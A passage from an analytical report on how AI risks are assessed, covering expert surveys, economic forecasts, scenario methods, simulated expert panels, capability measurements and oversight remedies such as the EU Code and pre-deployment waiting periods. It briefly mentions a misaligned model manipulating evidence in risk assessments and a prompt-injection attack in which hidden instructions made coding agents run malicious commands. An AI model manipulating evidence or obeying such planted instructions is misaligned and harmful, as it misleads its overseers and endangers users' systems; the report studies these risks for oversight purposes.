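Developers' risk reports focus on the first two and mostly omit the other three. Saeri and colleagues suggest the causes are structural, such as feedback between commercial and political power, and that safeguards on a model can't remove them. They favour competition policy and labour protection instead. They also warn that competition gives developers a reason to press for weaker rules, which could make both developers and regulators less careful.

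The study supports including unemployment and environmental harm in assessments, but the similar percentages don't mean similar harms. Lost pay of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, as would an engineered disease that killed more than a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of harm may not be equivalent.

The averages also hide disagreement. According to Saeri and colleagues, the experts differed sharply on catastrophic outcomes. If nine experts said 2% and one said 92%, the mean would be 11%, which none of them believes. People who volunteer for such a survey may also worry more than most, and specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but they used a threshold of 800 million deaths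 rather than one million.

The survey treats each risk separately. An expert who thinks that unemployment will weaken governments and that weak governments will fail to stop cyberattacks has nowhere to record the link. The 11% for unemployment and the 12% for attacks could both include this chain of events, or both leave it out.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the question of how good AI will become from the question of what that will do to the economy. Surveys often mix the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

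Respondents first gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

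They then forecast the American economy, both overall and for each scenario. The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| | Latest figure | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 63% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Workers' share of output | 55% | 54% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
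| AI's share of electricity use | 1% | 4% | 7% | 8% | 15% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the typical economist expects growth rates that the United States has seen before. The most common reason economists gave for not expecting faster growth was that businesses have taken decades to make good use of earlier technologies such as electricity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and slow data-centre construction. But they were very unsure, and their typical range for growth around 2050 in this scenario ran from 1% to 7%.

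Karger and colleagues then measured where the variation in the forecasts came from. For growth in 2030, about 95% of it lay within scenarios, and most of that was individual economists' own uncertainty. Leaving out this uncertainty isolates disagreement between economists:

- disagreement about growth within a given scenario: 16.1% of all variation
- disagreement connected to which scenario will happen: 0.3%

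Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 98% of the total (16.1 ÷ 16.4). Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about how the economy will absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI will improve.

This conclusion is probably right in direction but overstated, because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one. If one economist expects slow AI progress and another expects moderate progress, it counts their disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. Median growth for 2030 is 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one, so the two merged scenarios differ almost as much as the moderate and rapid ones. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that people may have imagined different AI abilities under the same scenario label.

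The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies on this study in its preliminary report but misreads one number. The Panel says the median forecast is for AI to contribute about 1.2% a year to total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital don't explain. In the study, 1.2% is the forecast growth in total factor productivity from all causes. Since it was already growing at about 1% a year, the additional growth is about 0.2 percentage points.

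The study reaches "projected" on the four-step scale, because it estimates how AI's abilities will affect jobs and electricity use. It doesn't reach "fed back". For example, economists estimated how a tax on heavy AI electricity users would affect economic growth and employment, but not how it would affect AI progress. Some respondents expected rapid AI progress to make a universal basic income politically inevitable, but they weren't asked whether that progress would also lead to stricter control of AI.

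### Inventing disasters and pricing them

Experts can only rate risks that someone has thought of, and Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody has imagined many of the possible AI disasters. They propose that one team invent detailed catastrophe scenarios and a second team, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process.

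Scenario analysis has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta. It specified 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, the time of day and the wind direction. These details let insurers work out which of their customers would be affected.

Carpenter and colleagues want the teams to stay independent, so that the people who write a frightening story don't also decide how likely it is. But independence can leave scenarios without usable probabilities, as Jackson and colleagues found. Repeating the process should help, because underwriters can send back a story that lacks the detail they need.

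Carpenter and colleagues open with the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the car. Yet their method suits sudden, discrete attacks better than diffuse harms like traffic jams, which have no single event for an underwriter to price.

One solution is to model the slow change as altering the rate of sudden events. In an invented example, a country has one major accounting fraud every ten years, costing €5 billion, so the expected loss is €0.5 billion a year. If a shortage of experienced auditors doubles the rate, the expected loss rises to €1 billion a year, and the underwriters can count the extra €0.5 billion as a cost of the shortage. The simplest version of Carpenter and colleagues' model assumes a constant rate, but they also extend it to risks that change over time.

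### AI models as expert panels

Workshops with real experts are slow and expensive. Ross and Ross replaced them with one AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played five experts discussing Germany's energy transition to 2050. The simulated experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs, and Ross and Ross instructed them to argue and not to agree too quickly. The panel chose 15 drivers with three states each, which gives over 14 million combinations, and scored the links between drivers for a cross-impact balance. A computer then simulated many possible pathways, varying the scores at random, and another simulated panel chose the pathway it preferred.

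The method is easy to repeat, and readers can check the stated reason for every score in the full transcripts, which run to over 250,000 words. People can also overrule the panel. But one model plays all five characters, so their judgements are not independent. An error in the model, such as treating scarce power as something that always stops AI, is likely to appear in all five.

The random variation offers only limited protection because it tests the panel's confident mistakes least. The panel rates its confidence in each score, and the computer varies high-confidence scores less. In the three-driver example, slow growth with tight power and a weak response stops being consistent once the score for tight power rises from −2 to above −1. If the panel is very confident, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the computer would almost never draw a score that high. With the lowest confidence, the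 standard deviation is 1.5, and about a quarter of draws would be high enough. These estimates assume a normal distribution and ignore the extra shocks that Ross and Ross add.

Ross and Ross mention that a different AI model could play each expert. That would help if the models had different weaknesses, which is doubtful because developers train them on similar text. A better test would be to ask a human panel and a simulated panel the same question about the near future and compare both forecasts with the outcome. A misaligned model could also manipulate the evidence in assessments of AI risk, as Anthropic warned.

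### Vivid stories, shared blind spots and missing probabilities

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, although the combined events can't be more likely than the break alone. If a scenario has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all five happening is about 33% (0.8⁵).

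Carpenter and colleagues want detailed scenarios because an underwriter can examine a specific chain of causes and find the weak link. They think this could also reduce exaggerated fears. Their argument is good as long as somebody also makes quantitative estimates. AI 2027 came with separate quantitative forecasts, but far more people will remember the story. The British approach of publishing five contrasting futures at least makes it harder to mistake one of them for a prediction.

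Delphi's anonymity stops a well-known panellist from dominating the discussion, but it can't correct blind spots that the whole panel shares. In the MIT-led study, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. In the economists' study, all four groups expected growth of around 2.5% in 2030, but Karger and colleagues suspect that a prominent chart of past growth, which all four had seen, may have pulled the forecasts towards historical rates.

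The best defence of these forecasts is that people can check them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, people will be able to see by 2030 whether economists, AI experts or superforecasters came closest. The results will help with the next set of forecasts, but they will come too late to inform decisions about the models that companies release before then.

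Scenarios without probabilities can't show whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the chance of a catastrophic attack is below one in 1,000. A plausible scenario shows only that the attack could happen, which is true whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 100,000.

The Government Office for Science replies that scenarios are for situations where more data and calculation can't settle the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. This is a good reply for governments choosing what to prepare for, since they often need only a rough probability. In an invented example, paying accounting firms to keep training people costs €100 million and would prevent €400 million of damage in a shortage. The payment is worthwhile if the chance of a shortage is above 25%,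 so officials only have to decide whether it is above or below that figure.

The reply doesn't help the developer with the one-in-1,000 limit, and the Delphi percentages don't help much either. Most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. But the experts were judging all AI systems together, so their answers can't show whether releasing a particular model is acceptable.

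Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different policy. The same technique could fill the gap left by the Delphi and economists' studies. A survey could replace a question about the likelihood of mass unemployment with two conditional ones. The first would ask what share of serious errors in AI-written accounts auditors will miss in 2035 if accounting firms hire 30% fewer trainees until 2030. The second would ask the same thing with normal hiring. The difference between the answers would be an estimate of one return link, which a later reliance drill could test.

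## How rapid capability change makes assessments outdated

A risk assessment describes AI at one moment, and developers have often released better models by the time officials act on it. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society unprotected. Feedbacks are even harder to assess because the links in a loop change at very different speeds. A list of the tasks AI can do goes out of date within months, but building a power line takes years and training an auditor takes about ten.

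### The speeds compared

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times skilled contractors on most of the software tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since the agent is usually several times faster than a person.

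The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can do doubles every four to seven months. If the doubling time is *d* months, task length grows over *t* months by a factor of:

growth = 2^(*t*/*d*)

If capability doubles every 7 months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 between two yearly assessments. If it doubles every 4 months, it grows by a factor of 8. The latest reported doubling time is 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and at that rate capability grows by a factor of about 10 in a year.

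The table uses the panel's range to show how far task length grows while other processes run their course.

| Process | Recent pace | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases | 2.5 months between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| Adoption | At least 700 million weekly users in a February 2026 report, over a billion in a July one | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
| Regular updates under the EU Code | 6 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
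| New York's RAISE Act | 9 months from signature to taking effect | 2.4 to 4.8 times |
| UN panel's main reports | 12 months | 3.3 to 8 times |
| Official job records linked to AI use | Danish data from December 2024, still in use in a 2026 study | 3.3 to 8 times or more |
| EU AI Act | Over 5 years from proposal to enforcement against frontier developers | Too long to extrapolate |
| Grid construction | 4 to 8 years for a transmission line in an advanced economy, by the IEA's estimate | Too long to extrapolate |

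The two user counts come from Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel, which may have counted differently. Many countries publish the number of people in work every month, which is faster than the table suggests for labour statistics, but those figures don't show which tasks employers gave to AI. The UN panel warns that AI's economic effects will stay hard to measure unless governments update their statistical systems and developers give them more access.

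Even measuring the models is slow. One METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Between 3 February and 8 May 2026, METR added seven new models to its list but had not measured three other recent ones. The tests also become outdated. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the new set already included relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. By May, METR was warning that its results above 16 hours were unreliable.

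### From half an hour to a working week

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. In November, METR published new measurements using far longer tasks than before, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, task length has grown 80-fold in nine months.

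Most of that jump is probably not progress. "Reliably" suggests a high success rate, whereas METR's best-known figure requires success only half of the time. By that easier standard, the best model that METR had measured by January 2026 could already do tasks of about five hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the working week is also a 50% figure, the 80-fold difference splits into two parts:

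5 hours ÷ 0.5 hours = 10 (mainly the easier standard)

40 hours ÷ 5 hours = 8 (progress)

METR published the two measurements 11 months apart. An eightfold increase over that period is three doublings, or one every 3.7 months, which is close to the reported rate. The February statement is therefore badly out of date, but comparing it with the November headline would overstate the change about tenfold.

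Forecasts also become outdated. In January, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of Cotra's original range is a 40-hour working week, so the range has held up better than the best guess.

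### Three ways an estimate decays

**The inputs age.** The exposure score based on GPT-4's ratings gives only half weight to tasks for which a model would need extra software. Agents now come with much of that software and can browse the web, run code and operate a whole computer. The trainee auditor in the earlier example scored 0.55, partly because three of the ten tasks needed such software. If it is now standard, the score becomes:

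(7 × 1 + 3 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.7

The old scores may still rank occupations in the right order. If so, studies that compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones remain useful, but a forecast that uses the scores to estimate how many tasks firms could automate is too low.

**New capabilities change the causal links between AI and harm.** A chatbot's bad advice does damage only if somebody follows it, but an agent can act without that human check and fail in new ways. The UN panel reports that attackers who hid instructions in documents or code that widely used coding agents read got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. An event tree drawn for chatbots has no branch for this attack, so updating the probabilities on its existing branches won't account for it. Current risk-modelling methods also can't adapt their probability distributions as conditions change, according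 to Jackson and colleagues, who call for institutions to maintain the models over time.

**Past data stop representing how AI is used now.** The UN panel's report contrasts a relative fall of roughly 15% in young Americans' employment in exposed jobs with effects near zero in Denmark, and treats the contrast as evidence that institutions matter. Institutions may well matter, but the American figure is seven months newer than the Danish records, which predate capable AI agents, so some of the contrast may come from the dates. The American figure was also out of date by the time the panel published its report, because the relative fall had grown.

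### Why older economic models may still hold

Social effects can lag far behind what models do in tests. METR warns that its tasks are much tidier than real jobs, which usually involve other people and goals that no program can score. The human completion times it reports are also for people new to a project, and an experienced employee would be faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in METR's November tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

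The gap is large inside AI companies too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's.

Firms also take time to reorganise. Electricity reached factories decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors. The UN panel expects AI to follow a similar "J-curve", in which companies pay for training, data and new procedures before output rises. Expanding the power supply adds further delay, because a better model can't shorten the wait for a transmission line by much.

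Older economic models therefore stay useful for longer than older capability estimates. An equation relating productivity, prices and employment in accounting applies to AI agents as well as to spreadsheets. An assessor has to update the productivity figure but can keep the equation, at least until AI can do the whole audit.

The argument is good, but it supports less delay than it seems to. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If task length inside OpenAI doubled every 3.6 months, today's forecast would come true there in about 18 months:

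log₂ 33 × 3.6 ≈ 18 months

Naam reports that the gap is growing, so the real delay is probably longer. Even three years would be short for a profession that needs ten to train an expert. The J-curve also makes reassuring data hard to interpret, because it predicts weak effects in the early years whether or not large ones follow. Some effects also occur before firms reorganise. For example, an AI-assisted discovery of software flaws forced government agencies to patch within weeks.

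An assessor can deal with this by giving each link its own expiry date. An estimate of how long auditors take to qualify might stay valid for five years, while a list of the audit tasks that AI can do needs checking every few months. Redoing the whole assessment whenever a model comes out would waste effort on links that change slowly, and a yearly review would miss changes in the faster ones.

### Which remedies would detect a feedback

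How soon anyone notices a feedback loop depends mostly on where its steps take place. The automation of AI research happens within a few companies, while the training loop runs from AI companies through employers to the people who will check AI's work in the 2030s. The table gives rough judgements of how soon each remedy could detect these two loops.

| Remedy | Automation of AI research | Training loop |
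|---|---|---|
| Interim reports by the UN panel | Months after others publish evidence | The same, if the panel chooses the topic |
| Developers' usage data | Weeks for the first signs | Weeks for tasks moving to AI, but hiring and skills don't show |
| Indicators that trigger a reassessment | As soon as an indicator crosses its limit | About a year for hiring or for yearly tests of staff |
| Reviews under the EU Code | Up to six months | Only if the developer has listed the risk |
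| A wait before using a new model for research | Detects nothing itself, but gives testers 2 to 13 weeks | Not at all |

The UN panel can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. Its list of possible topics includes the environment, legal systems and financial markets. A brief on legal systems could examine whether AI-written claims are overwhelming courts. Work and employment are not on the list, although the panel can add topics. Briefs review existing research, so they can't reveal a feedback that nobody has studied.

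The EU Code suggests monitoring a model after release by methods that include analysing logs while protecting users' privacy and talking regularly to the people affected. A developer could see from its logs within weeks that accounting firms had gone from asking for help with audits to handing over whole audits. It could not see from them whether the firms then hired fewer trainees, so a statistical office would have to link the logs to payroll records.

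The UN panel points out that developers have no common standard for analysing usage, so nobody can simply add up their figures. Developers also can't see how people use downloaded models. If an accounting firm switched to such a model, it could automate more of its work while appearing in the logs to have stopped using AI.

The best test so far of whether a feedback can be detected from inside is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought that AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The estimate was published a year after the acceleration began, even though all the main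 links in the feedback were inside one company and METR had unusually good access. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so other researchers can't check the estimate properly.

Under the Code, a developer has to state the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, or if the way people use the model changes materially, the developer has to update its report to the AI Office. This could work well for slow effects. To use invented figures, a developer that accepts the risk to accounting because firms still train 2,000 people a year could promise to reassess if the number falls below 1,600. But these conditions apply only to risks the developer has already identified.

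The Code also requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, for instance if a model's abilities haven't changed or a more capable model is due in less than a month. At the latest reported pace, task length roughly triples in six months. A cheaper, older model that thousands of accounting firms rely on could stop getting these regular updates, although a material change in its use would still require one.

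The reports are more useful for tracking the research loop. Developers must describe how they use a model to develop, oversee and evaluate other models, and outline how they will use AI to improve it over the next six months. The AI Office could compare successive reports to see whether people are handing more of this work to AI. Each company must also review its whole framework at least once a year and consider how it expects to develop and sell models over the following 12 months. This review would be a natural place to look for feedbacks, but the Code doesn't require companies to do so.

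In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

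A 14-day wait before researchers can use a new model is about as long as one METR evaluation takes, so it leaves no time to investigate a surprising result. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow repeated tests and some outside review. It would slow the research loop only modestly, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

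Critics want much more than Amodei proposes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver has to stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

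Their dispute is about whether safety research can keep up, and a delay of a few months would do little for the slower feedback loops. Lawmakers could make the delay more useful by requiring developers to share the new model's results on ordinary occupational tasks before it ends. A labour ministry can't measure an effect on hiring in 90 days, but it would know from these results which jobs to monitor.
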